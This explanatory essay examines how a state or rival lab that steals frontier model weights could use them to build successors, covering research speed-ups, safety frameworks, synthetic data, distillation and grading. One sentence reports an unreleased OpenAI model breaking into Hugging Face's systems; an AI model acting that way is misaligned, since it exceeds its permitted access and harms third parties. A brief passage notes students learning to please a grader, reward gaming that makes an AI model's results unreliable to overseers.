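# Using a stolen frontier model to help build its successors

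## What does a stolen model offer beyond its own abilities?

The AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini consist of weights, a very long list of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds to its input. The weights hold everything the model has learned, and they are stored in a file that works just as well when copied. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, remove its refusals and train it further.

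Most discussion of stolen weights concerns misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with weapons. A rival laboratory or a state can also use the stolen model to help build better models. Here, the developer is the laboratory that trained the model, the thief is the rival or state that holds the copy, and a successor is any later model that the thief trains using the stolen one.

Developers build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, and each error adjusts its weights slightly. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. This stage includes showing the model examples of good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.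 Running the trained model is called inference. A single answer takes little computing power, but thousands of copies running continuously need many chips, and a thief needs these in addition to the chips it uses for training.

There are lawful ways to use a strong model too. Most customers pay for access through an interface, where they send text and get text back. The developer keeps the weights, can watch the traffic and can cut a customer off. Some companies publish open-weight models, which anyone may download. A laboratory can also train its own model on another model's outputs without having its weights, a method called distillation. Several American developers have accused rivals of doing this on a large scale through paid accounts. The value of a theft is what it adds to what the thief could have done with its own, open-weight or rented models.

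### A jump and a steeper slope

When a thief steals a more capable model, the ability of the thief's best model jumps to the level of the stolen one. This jump is the level gain. If nothing else changes, the thief's own research continues at its old pace, and the thief's best model does not improve until the thief's own models catch up with the stolen one. After that, the theft has no further effect.

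If the stolen model helps the thief's researchers, their own rate of progress increases and they build successors sooner.

For illustration, suppose the thief is twelve months behind the developer, meaning it would need twelve months to build a model as good as the stolen one without help. If the stolen model makes the thief's research 1.5 times as fast, it needs only eight months. In general, a speed-up of s shortens T months of work to T/s months, which saves T × (1 − 1/s). Doubling the speed saves half the time and a fivefold speed-up saves four fifths, so the first increases in speed save the most time.

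The time saved depends heavily on how much the thief's existing models already speed up its research. If they already made it 1.3 times as fast, the job would have taken a little over nine months without the stolen model, so the theft saves about five weeks.

Researchers with AI help can write code and plan experiments much faster, but they still have to wait for chips to run the experiments. The labour speed-up (how many times faster the researchers work) is therefore usually larger than the overall research speed-up (how many times faster AI progress goes as a result). AI Lab Watch, a newsletter on how AI companies handle safety, roughly estimates that if AI made a company's employees ten times faster, the company's overall progress would be only about three times faster, because computing power counts for more than labour. That is one writer's estimate in a footnote, and the true ratio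 might be quite different, but it is hard to dispute that overall progress would speed up less than labour.

A stolen model can speed up the development of a successor in three ways. It can write training material (synthetic data) for the successor to learn from. It can act as a grader, scoring and labelling other models' answers to determine which ones training should reinforce. It can also do research and engineering, such as writing the training code, running experiments and finding out why a run failed. The first two contribute directly to the successor's training, while the third speeds up the work of the people and systems that design it.

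### What the weights give away

Stolen weights mostly do not teach the thief how the developer built the model. Dave Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and by his own account hasty list of motives for theft, that the weights reveal little beyond the model's architecture. The architecture is how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and how they connect. The thief does not get the training data, the training code, or the long record of experiments from which the developer learned which ideas work.

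Banerjee allows that some trade secrets may have ended up in the weights if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, or if the model keeps learning while in use. The thief could then get them out by asking the model. A commenter on the post doubted this, arguing that current models cannot recite the methods used to produce them, but thought the weights might reveal something about the training data. Banerjee also notes that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets as well. This is plausible, and it makes the model's own contribution harder to measure, because some of what a thief gains from a break-in would come from stolen documents and code.

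So the speed gain has to come mainly from what the model can do. Banerjee distinguishes between released and unreleased models. If open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months, a stolen copy of a released model is worth little more than a free download. An unreleased model could be worth much more. He imagines a GPT-8 that OpenAI uses only internally and that makes its AI research five times as fast. A thief could use the stolen model to speed up its own research fivefold, which would make it far easier for a lagging country to leap ahead. If the unreleased model didn't speed up research, Banerjee is less sure that it would be worth stealing, particularly because a theft might lead the laboratories to tighten security so much that the attacker would get only one chance.

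The distinction seems right, but a thief probably would not get the full fivefold speed-up. A speed-up measured at OpenAI depends on OpenAI's chips, software tools and staff as well as on the model. A thief with a tenth of the chips can run fewer copies and test fewer of their ideas. Banerjee also does not say whether the fivefold figure is a labour speed-up or an overall one, and on AI Lab Watch's conversion the difference would be large. The figure could also be too low for a thief, because a laboratory that is some way behind spends part of its time rediscovering what the leader already knows, and a more advanced model may be especially good at shortening that work.

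The number of unreleased models may soon grow. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* on November 30 that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development. If a laboratory keeps building and using such models internally without releasing them, the baseline of models that anyone can rent stays the same, and a stolen copy becomes more useful to the thief.

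### No confirmed case

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review by more than a hundred experts, reported no known confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. No developer or government has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights since then.

This is weak evidence that none has happened. A state that stole a model would have good reasons to keep quiet, including the diplomatic cost and the risk that every laboratory would tighten its defences. The developer might not know either. Banerjee points out that a developer could easily recognise its own model if the thief published it or sold access to it, for instance by training in a secret passphrase that triggers a telltale response. But the developer can't run this test if the thief keeps the model in its own data centre to write training data and debug code. That makes help with building successors one of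 the hardest uses of a stolen model to observe from outside.

The evidence on the speed gain is therefore indirect, and each kind has its own weakness.

- Laboratories report how much their own models help them. OpenAI says its AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. This is the closest match to what a thief would be doing, but it comes from companies with far more chips than most thieves would have, and a day of agent work is a measure of activity and not of progress.
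- Researchers have used open-weight models to generate data and to grade answers, in experiments that anyone can repeat. The models concerned are weaker than the ones worth stealing.
- Distillation through paid accounts shows what a rival can get from outputs alone, which is a floor for what it could get from the weights.
- Forecasters have built quantitative models and scenarios, such as AI 2027, whose authors imagine China stealing an American laboratory's model and using it for research. These are useful for working out what follows from a given speed-up. They cannot establish that the speed-up is real.

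### Why developers tie security to research ability

The clearest sign that developers take the speed gain seriously is in their frontier safety frameworks, public documents in which a company lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections it would then apply. Twelve companies had published one by the time of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Eleven of the twelve frameworks covered the security of weights, and six listed automated AI research, in some form, among the dangers.

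Several frameworks use a scale of five security levels from RAND, an American research institute. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and most insiders. Level 4 should withstand the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and level 5 should withstand their highest-priority operations. The table compares the thresholds for research ability in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

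| Developer | What the model has to do | Security response |
|---|---|---|
| Google, acceleration | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Level 3 |
| Google, automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Level 4, if the whole field adopts it |
| Anthropic | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or plausibly account for a doubled rate of AI progress | Roughly level 4 as a recommendation to the industry; security research as the company's own plan |
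| OpenAI, High | Help as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assigned to every researcher, compared with 2024 | OpenAI's own "High" security standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Do research at a superhuman level, or deliver a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months running | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Google gives the most direct account of the danger from theft. For models that could help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation, it recommends security level 2+, which is level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. It recommends levels 3 and 4 only for models that can speed up AI research. States might well want a model that helps with cyberattacks, but defenders can adapt after a theft, so Google does not think heavier security justifies the harm to innovation. With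 a model that speeds up AI research, the concern is what the thief builds next. Google warns that a thief with free use of one could find it much easier to "progress to yet more powerful models".

Google considers the danger somewhat smaller at the lower of its two thresholds, because it expects acceleration to come from whole systems of models built into a company's workflows, which would make the weights alone less useful to a thief. This directly challenges Banerjee's fivefold transfer. The argument applies more to a criminal gang, which has no research workflow to plug the model into, than to a large rival laboratory, which already has one and may have stolen the developer's as well. At the higher threshold, where the model can do the work of any team, Google no longer makes this allowance and considers only whether the thief has enough computing power. The company also says it may relax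 its recommendations where public models with weaker security have much the same abilities, which amounts to measuring the harm of a theft against the baseline.

Anthropic's threshold is broader, covering research in any field where fast progress could upset the balance of power between states. It tests AI research first because faster progress there could quickly bring on all the other dangers. The company recommends that developers at this threshold be able to argue that stealing the weights would not make anyone, including groups backed by a top-tier state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to it alone, because if a careful company stopped to improve its security, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical AI development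 work and use AI to search the logs for threats.

The second half of Anthropic's threshold is about the overall rate of progress. Anthropic (2026) reworded it in April 2026 because readers could have taken "doubling" to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. If the rate of progress doubles, two such years of progress happen in one, and effective scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9). By AI Lab Watch's rough conversion, researchers would have to work several times faster for the rate of progress to double.

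OpenAI explains its two thresholds mainly in terms of control, since research might go too fast for the company's oversight to keep up. The Critical threshold is also much higher than Anthropic's. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that a fivefold pace, sustained for several months, would let about three years' worth of progress accumulate before the threshold was reached, and that OpenAI never defines what counts as a generation. A model that tripled the pace of research would be extremely valuable to a thief, but under these rules OpenAI would have to guard it only to its High standard, which AI Lab Watch found vague and judged to be around level 2 or slightly better. The rules may soon change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026),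 after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models.

AI Lab Watch, writing about earlier versions of the Google and Anthropic frameworks, thinks that even level 4 is far too low for models that greatly accelerate research. It argues that if a rival can take such a model as soon as it exists, the developer cannot use its lead to slow down for safety without being overtaken. The newsletter wants companies to prepare for level 5, but concedes that this would probably take a couple of years, slow research and put any company that did it alone at a disadvantage. Anthropic describes much the same difficulty.

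In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. One day earlier, in the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

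The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Outsiders cannot easily check, because Anthropic also redacted some of its forecasts for future models from an outside assessment by METR. Anthropic described the redacted material as confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

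## How can a stolen model produce training data for a better model?

Developers already train new models on text that older models wrote. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes making about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of synthetic text for pretraining. The whole corpus for four of the models was 22 trillion tokens. A thief could use a stolen model in the same way, as a "teacher" that writes training data for its successor, the "student".

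The stolen model can rewrite web pages for pretraining, work through problems step by step, carry out computer tasks while software records every action, and invent new tasks with automatic tests of success. Only some of this work needs a very strong model, so a stolen frontier model is worth much more for some kinds of data than for others.

### From prompts to a training set

Most pipelines follow roughly the same steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes them in unusual detail.

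1. Choose prompts. Very easy questions teach the student little, and impossible ones produce no usable answers. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe having a model answer each question several times. They threw a question out if the answers all agreed or had nothing in common.
2. Sample answers. The teacher attempts each prompt several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
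3. Check the answers. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the teacher's code against tests. DeepSeek kept only correct answers, and had an earlier model compare them with the reference where a simple rule could not. Abdin and colleagues lacked reliable solutions to many of their questions, so they took the most common answer as the right one.
4. Filter what is left. A correct answer can still be a bad example. DeepSeek removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read.
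5. Remove duplicates. Near-copies waste training and make the student's output more uniform. Developers also remove anything that overlaps with benchmark questions, because it would inflate the student's scores.
6. Train. For each prompt, training adjusts the student's weights to make the chosen answer more probable, token by token.

DeepSeek's finished training set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, and about three quarters of them were reasoning problems. The set totaled roughly 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek had used to pretrain the underlying model. A set this small can still improve a model a great deal if the answers are good enough.

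### The arithmetic of rejection sampling

Rejection sampling means generating many answers and keeping those that pass a check. Suppose the teacher solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 20%, the chance of at least one correct answer in sixteen attempts is 1 − 0.8^16, or about 97%. A model that usually gets a problem wrong can therefore almost always supply a correct solution, given enough attempts.

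If p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, is 1%, sixteen attempts produce a correct answer only 15% of the time. A correct answer takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 100 here, and about 350 attempts are needed for a 97% chance of getting one. DeepSeek's maths solutions average about 6,100 tokens, so one correct solution to such a problem would take about 600,000 tokens on average.

The computing power needed depends on how fast the model generates text and how many of its attempts succeed. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) puts the output of a 70-billion-parameter model in one earlier project at about 1.1 million tokens per chip-hour. (Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights.) At that rate, a set the size of DeepSeek's would take around 20,000 chip-hours if one attempt in five succeeded, or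 about eight days on 100 chips. If one in a hundred succeeded, it would take the same chips more than five months. A frontier model is probably larger and slower, but a thief with thousands of chips would have many times the computing power needed for the one-in-five case.

An average score doesn't show how much p varies from problem to problem. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, on a single attempt, and 90.0% within 64 attempts. If it had a 79.8% chance on every problem, 64 attempts would have solved them all. Its chance on the remaining tenth must therefore have been close to zero, and finding solutions to those problems by further sampling would have taken a lot of compute.

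Errors in the check also do more damage on hard problems. Suppose a check passes every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If the teacher succeeds 20% of the time, about 4% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it succeeds 1% of the time, about half are wrong. So the check needs to be nearly perfect on hard problems, which would be the most useful to a successor.

### Can a student surpass its teacher?

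One objection is that a model trained to imitate the stolen model can at most match it. If so, the stolen model's output would be of little use to a thief who wants a better model.

A student model trained on everything its teacher produces will generally be no better than the teacher. But if developers check the teacher's outputs and discard the failures, the student learns only from the successes. Even on a problem the teacher solves one time in five, every solution the student trains on is correct.

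The cleanest test comes from image generators. *What to Practice and What to Trust* (2026) compares students trained on the same prompts with and without checked targets. The student trained on the teacher's first attempts scored at the level of a single teacher attempt. The student trained on checked targets scored 91.4 with one attempt, between the teacher's best of two attempts (91.1) and best of four (93.6). This gain over the teacher is real but limited, and it may be larger or smaller for language models.

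Phi-4 is the best-known example among language models. It has 14 billion parameters, and its teacher was GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. Abdin and colleagues built 50 kinds of synthetic dataset, totaling about 400 billion tokens, starting each from excerpts of real books, web pages and code. Phi-4 scored 56.1 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 80.4 on MATH, a set of competition problems. GPT-4o scored 50.6 and 74.6. Phi-4 also did better than much larger models on mathematics contests held after the team had collected its data, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the result.

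Besides GPT-4o's output, Phi-4's training data included filtered web text, licensed books and tens of millions of real questions and solutions. Its developers found real questions substantially more effective than synthetic ones. Phi-4 still scored below GPT-4o on HumanEval, a coding test (82.6 against 90.6), and far below it on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts (3.0 against 39.4). Checking a teacher model's output can pick out good reasoning, but it can't add facts missing from that output, and a small student model can store fewer facts.

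DeepSeek's development of R1 is closer to the thief's situation because the student was as large as the teacher. An intermediate version of R1 generated the reasoning examples for the next version, which scored 78.1 on AIME 2024, up from 74.0. Its score on a code-editing test rose from 25.6 to 44.8, though DeepSeek attributes most of that gain to other material it added at the same time. One maths score fell slightly. A final round of reinforcement learning then raised the AIME score to 79.8. A model's checked output can therefore help to train a better model of the same size, but in this case the gain in reasoning from one round was modest.

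A teacher's answers may harm the student on problems the teacher cannot solve. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher supplies a correction at every token. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) points out that a confident but wrong teacher pushes the student strongly in the wrong direction. The paper proposes having the teacher try each prompt first and using its corrections only if it does well enough. Otherwise the student learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a program scoring its attempts. The student can then surpass the teacher, because the reward depends on whether the answer works, not on whether the teacher would have written it.

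### Worked reasoning

DeepSeek also measured how much a strong teacher model helps a weaker base model. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on R1's 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. It trained another copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no examples from R1.

| Test | Distilled from R1 | Reinforcement learning alone | R1 itself |
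|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 72.6 | 47.0 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 94.3 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 62.1 | 55.0 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2 | 40.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, and DeepSeek says distillation also needed far less computing power. The gap in scores was smaller in a similar comparison by the French company Mistral, cited in *Scale or Reason?* (2025), where the distilled model averaged 60.71 and the model trained with reinforcement learning alone averaged 58.91.

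The student also scored below its teacher on all four of DeepSeek's tests. This kind of distillation quickly brings a weaker base model most of the way to the teacher's level, which is very useful to a laboratory that has only the teacher's outputs. A thief already has the teacher and could also start training from the stolen weights. For the thief, worked reasoning is more valuable for training a larger or better pretrained model, or for preparing a model for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek likewise concludes that going further may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

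Training a model on a stronger model's records can make later reinforcement learning much more effective. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone raised an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters from an average score of 2.7 to only 3.6 on three tests of coding and computer use. When the model was first trained on a stronger model's records, it scored 15.1, and reinforcement learning then raised its score to 21.7. A model that almost never succeeds gets almost no rewards to learn from, and a stronger model's examples can help it succeed often enough to learn.

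A thief who holds the weights also sees all of the teacher's reasoning, which seems to make the training data more useful. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), student models that learned to use websites from complete records succeeded on 41.5% of tasks. The success rate fell to 33.6% when the records left out the teacher's reasoning, and to 26.8% when the reasoning was cut off after 250 characters per step.

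The weights also reveal the probability of every possible next token, which provides a student model with more information than the one token the teacher chose. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that many paid interfaces do not include these probabilities. Having them may not help a thief much, though. *OmniOPD* (2026) describes a substitute method that needs only the teacher's text and frequently outperformed the standard method, which had full access to the probabilities.

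### Rephrased web text

According to *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), frontier pretraining is shifting from being limited by computing power to being limited by the supply of good human text. One response is to have a model rewrite existing pages as clear prose, questions and answers, or exercises. The facts come from the page, so the model needs to write well but not to know much.

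Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. At the larger data budgets, a model trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy at predicting text 5 to 10 times faster than one trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and textbooks that a model wrote from scratch did worse than web text. Serious developers would probably gain less, because they filter their web text carefully and the web text in this study was unfiltered. Faster pretraining would also shorten only one part of the work on a successor.

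A larger model does not always produce better training data. Kang and colleagues had models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages. The 8-billion model produced better training data than the 3-billion model, but the 70-billion model brought no further improvement, and its text was consistently worse for one style of rewriting.

Niklaus and colleagues found that results levelled off at an even smaller teacher size, in experiments that generated over a trillion tokens. A student with 1.2 billion parameters averaged 15.31 on twelve benchmarks when a teacher with 1 billion parameters had rewritten the text, and 14.76 when the teacher had 27 billion. For their largest student, with 6.2 billion parameters, the figures were 16.85 and 16.69. A larger teacher clearly helped with only one prompt, a complicated one that asked the teacher to plan before rewriting, and a teacher with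 4 billion parameters did best on it. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also found little difference between teachers of 8 and 70 billion parameters, but a teacher with 1 billion was too weak to be useful. The minimum size therefore depends on the model and the method.

Variety seems to be part of the reason a model that writes better doesn't produce better training data. Niklaus and colleagues compared two teacher models of the same size. One followed the instructions perfectly, but 7,619 of its 10,000 exercises opened with the same word. The other gave a complete solution only 68% of the time, but its writing was much more varied, and the models trained on its output performed better.

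Niklaus and colleagues used a small teacher model and good prompts to rewrite pages into 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 chip-hours. An earlier project with a 70-billion-parameter teacher used about 352,000 chip-hours to produce 400 billion tokens. Using a stolen frontier model for this rewriting would waste chips that the thief could use for something harder.

These students were tiny by frontier standards, and the teachers were not frontier models either. A very capable teacher might add explanations and connections that a small one can't, and a very large student might benefit from them. Kang and colleagues say their trends still need testing on models with more than 100 billion parameters. But the public evidence gives no reason to steal a model for this purpose.

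### Records of agents at work

An agent's record, or trajectory, lists each command it gave, what the computer returned, and often the reasoning in between. A student model trains on the record much as it would on a worked solution. Two studies from June 2026 found that the most capable agent did not leave the most useful records.

In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) turned questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow into tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. They collected 8,100 records of successful attempts from each of four teacher models, on the same tasks, and trained student models of two sizes on them. The scores are percentages on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of similar work.

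| Teacher | Teacher's own score | 8-billion student | 32-billion student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

The weakest agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, was the best teacher. Yang and colleagues think this is because it often inspected the relevant file or folder before acting. It did so before 13.4% of its actions, compared with 2.5% for Claude. Claude could often go straight to the solution, which a weaker student cannot learn to do from a record of Claude's actions. When the researchers left DeepSeek's inspection steps out of the training data, the larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Even training on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed attempts produced a slightly better large student than training on 8,100 of Claude's successes.

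Raoof and colleagues found much the same thing with different tasks and teachers. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of their five teachers on the benchmarks but produced the weakest students, which did much worse than those taught by GLM-4.7, an older open-weight model. The choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of teacher. The student's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, varied by about 30 percentage points depending on which of 95 sources the tasks came from.

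I would not conclude from this that a stolen frontier model makes a bad teacher.

Yang and colleagues used only tasks that all four teachers had solved, which excludes the hard tasks where a stronger teacher would help most. Their students were also small, and a frontier-sized successor might follow Claude's shortcuts more easily. A thief could instruct or train the stolen model to work in smaller, more visible steps. The strongest teachers in both studies were closed models, whose interfaces may have hidden part of their reasoning.

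A better teacher can still help if its style suits the student and the student is strong enough to follow it. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) compares two generations of teacher, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1, in an otherwise identical pipeline. With the newer teacher, a student with 9 billion parameters rose from 68.2% to 74.5% on one measure and from 54.2% to 65.4% on another. Most of the other students improved too, but the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, got slightly worse.

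### New tasks with automatic checks

Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of new tasks, each with a reliable way to tell success from failure. A stolen model can build these tasks as well as solve them. In one system that *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys, one agent sets up the software environment, another writes the tests, and a third writes the problem description. Yang and colleagues' pipeline also writes a reference solution and keeps the task only if that solution passes the tests.

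*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 checkable programming tasks, which Alibaba's Qwen team built from changes to real software projects and from bugs it inserted on purpose. The correct code already exists before a bug is inserted, so a teacher model can create tasks that it could not solve itself.

Getting old software to run is a common obstacle to building training environments. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that installs what a project needs and runs its tests. Better tools raised the agent's success rate from 16.5% to 57.2%, and it produced more than 100,000 working environments. The report warns that an environment can pass crude checks even if the intended tests never run. A student model trained in such an environment would be rewarded even if its code didn't work.

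The tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the student. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) makes existing tasks harder, easier or more varied to keep them near the limit of what the current model can do. In its comparison, four methods each used between 2.27 and 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 working environments, or roughly 25,000 tokens per environment. At that rate, 100,000 environments would take about 2.5 billion tokens, fewer than DeepSeek's set of worked solutions.

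New tasks also help when a pipeline runs out of variety. Raoof and colleagues found that recording more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping somewhere above 30,000 examples. They then had a model rewrite 997 of the tasks into more than 21,000 variants, and the student models kept improving up to 100,000 examples.

None of these sources measures how much a stronger task-writer would help, but it would probably get more of the difficult projects running and write tests that are harder to cheat. A model has to judge essays, research plans and other work without a clear right answer, because no program can check them.

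### Model collapse

Another objection is that training on synthetic data degrades a model. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 for what happens when each generation of models trains only on the previous generation's output. Errors build up, variety disappears, and the models eventually become useless.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) argued that model collapse happens because each generation discards the earlier data. It found that models do not collapse if synthetic data accumulate alongside the original human data.

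A simple example shows why. Suppose each generation estimates the average of some quantity from a fixed number of samples, and the first estimate, from real data, has an error variance of v. If each later generation sees only samples drawn from the previous estimate, it adds another v, so the variance after G generations is G × v, which grows without limit. If each generation keeps all the earlier data, generation G's new samples make up only 1/G of the total and add only v/G² to the variance. The variance is then v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds π²/6 × v, or about 1.64v. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) argues that this limit applies to a wide family of statistical models.

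The dispute is not entirely over. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing in real data does not generally prevent the damage unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that the damage can be worse in larger models. Its theory concerns much simpler models than those a thief would train, and it compares synthetic data with the same amount of real data, which a developer that has run short of real text does not have. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data is enough to prevent collapse in models that meet certain mathematical conditions, but that some other models collapse anyway. That proof assumes that nothing corrects the synthetic data along the way, whereas rejection sampling does.

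Experiments on language models suggest that the type of data matters. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse when they trained on rephrased text, but training on textbooks written from scratch did produce the pattern that the theory predicts. Both results come from a single round of training. Niklaus and colleagues tested four formats of synthetic text, and each gave better results when mixed with real web text than when used alone. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that small models pretrained only on synthetic text, based on sources such as Wikipedia, were more factually accurate than web-trained models of similar size. An open dataset with the same name as the one in that paper came last among four synthetic datasets in Niklaus and colleagues' comparison, which used different benchmarks.

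Model collapse seems avoidable for a thief building one successor. A rival laboratory can keep training on the large store of human text it already has, and it can check much of what the stolen model writes.

### Which data need a frontier teacher?

| Kind of data | What has worked in public experiments | What a stolen frontier model might add |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased web text | Teachers with 1 to 8 billion parameters | Nothing that anyone has measured |
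| Worked reasoning | Strong reasoning models, including open-weight ones | Solutions to problems that open-weight models almost never solve |
| Agents' records | Open-weight models that work in visible steps | Successful records of tasks that other agents fail |
| Tasks with checks | Coding agents with good tools | Harder projects and more reliable tests, though this is untested |

Stealing a model to write training data therefore helps mostly with hard problems. Suppose the best open-weight model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and the stolen model solves it once in five. The stolen model then needs 200 times fewer attempts per correct solution, and far fewer wrong answers pass an imperfect check. On a problem that the open-weight model solves half the time, the stolen model could at best halve the number of attempts, and it might well cost more to run if it is larger.

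To produce training data with the stolen model, the thief needs many problems of the right difficulty and reliable ways to check the answers. The developer's own problems and tests do not come with the weights. A laboratory that already trains reasoning models will have many problems and tests of its own and can use the stolen model to make more, so it would gain much more from the theft than a group starting from nothing.

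## How can a stolen model serve as grader and labeller?

During reinforcement learning, developers use a second model, the grader, to score answers that no program can check. A thief could use the stolen model as the grader.

At least one AI company seems to have already wanted a rival's model as a grader. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to send Claude more than 150,000 requests, including some to score answers against rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer). This made Claude a reward model, a grader whose scores serve directly as the training signal.

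### The training loop

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical version of the loop. The model in training writes 16 answers to the same prompt, and the grader scores each one. The training program then adjusts the weights to make answers that scored above the group's average more probable and those that scored below it less probable. The updated model writes the next batch of answers.

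Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so training reinforces the first answer, discourages the last and leaves the other two roughly alone. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), late in one run, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of the prompts. As a successor improves, its answers become harder to tell apart, which is one reason to want a strong grader.

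### Methods of grading

In the oldest method, comparison, people choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts their choices. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so they prefer an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI used a model to make many of these choices, guided by a written list of principles. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had its Kimi K2 model compare its own answers in 2025. Comparison suits writing and advice, where it is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one.

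A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions. In one example from Gunjal and colleagues, the task is to work out how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The criteria include applying the right formula, recommending a safe dose for the first four hours and explaining why the doctor should not correct the whole deficit at once. A language model wrote these rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. In the simplest version, the score is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If two essential criteria weigh 1.0 each, two important ones 0.7 each and an optional one 0.3, an answer that misses only the two important ones scores 2.3/3.7, or 62%.

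Showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark worked slightly better. Compared with a mark from 1 to 10 given without a rubric, this raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by up to 7% on the GPQA science questions. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the HealthBench test, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini marks highly. The GPQA gain is smaller but more convincing, because those questions are multiple choice.

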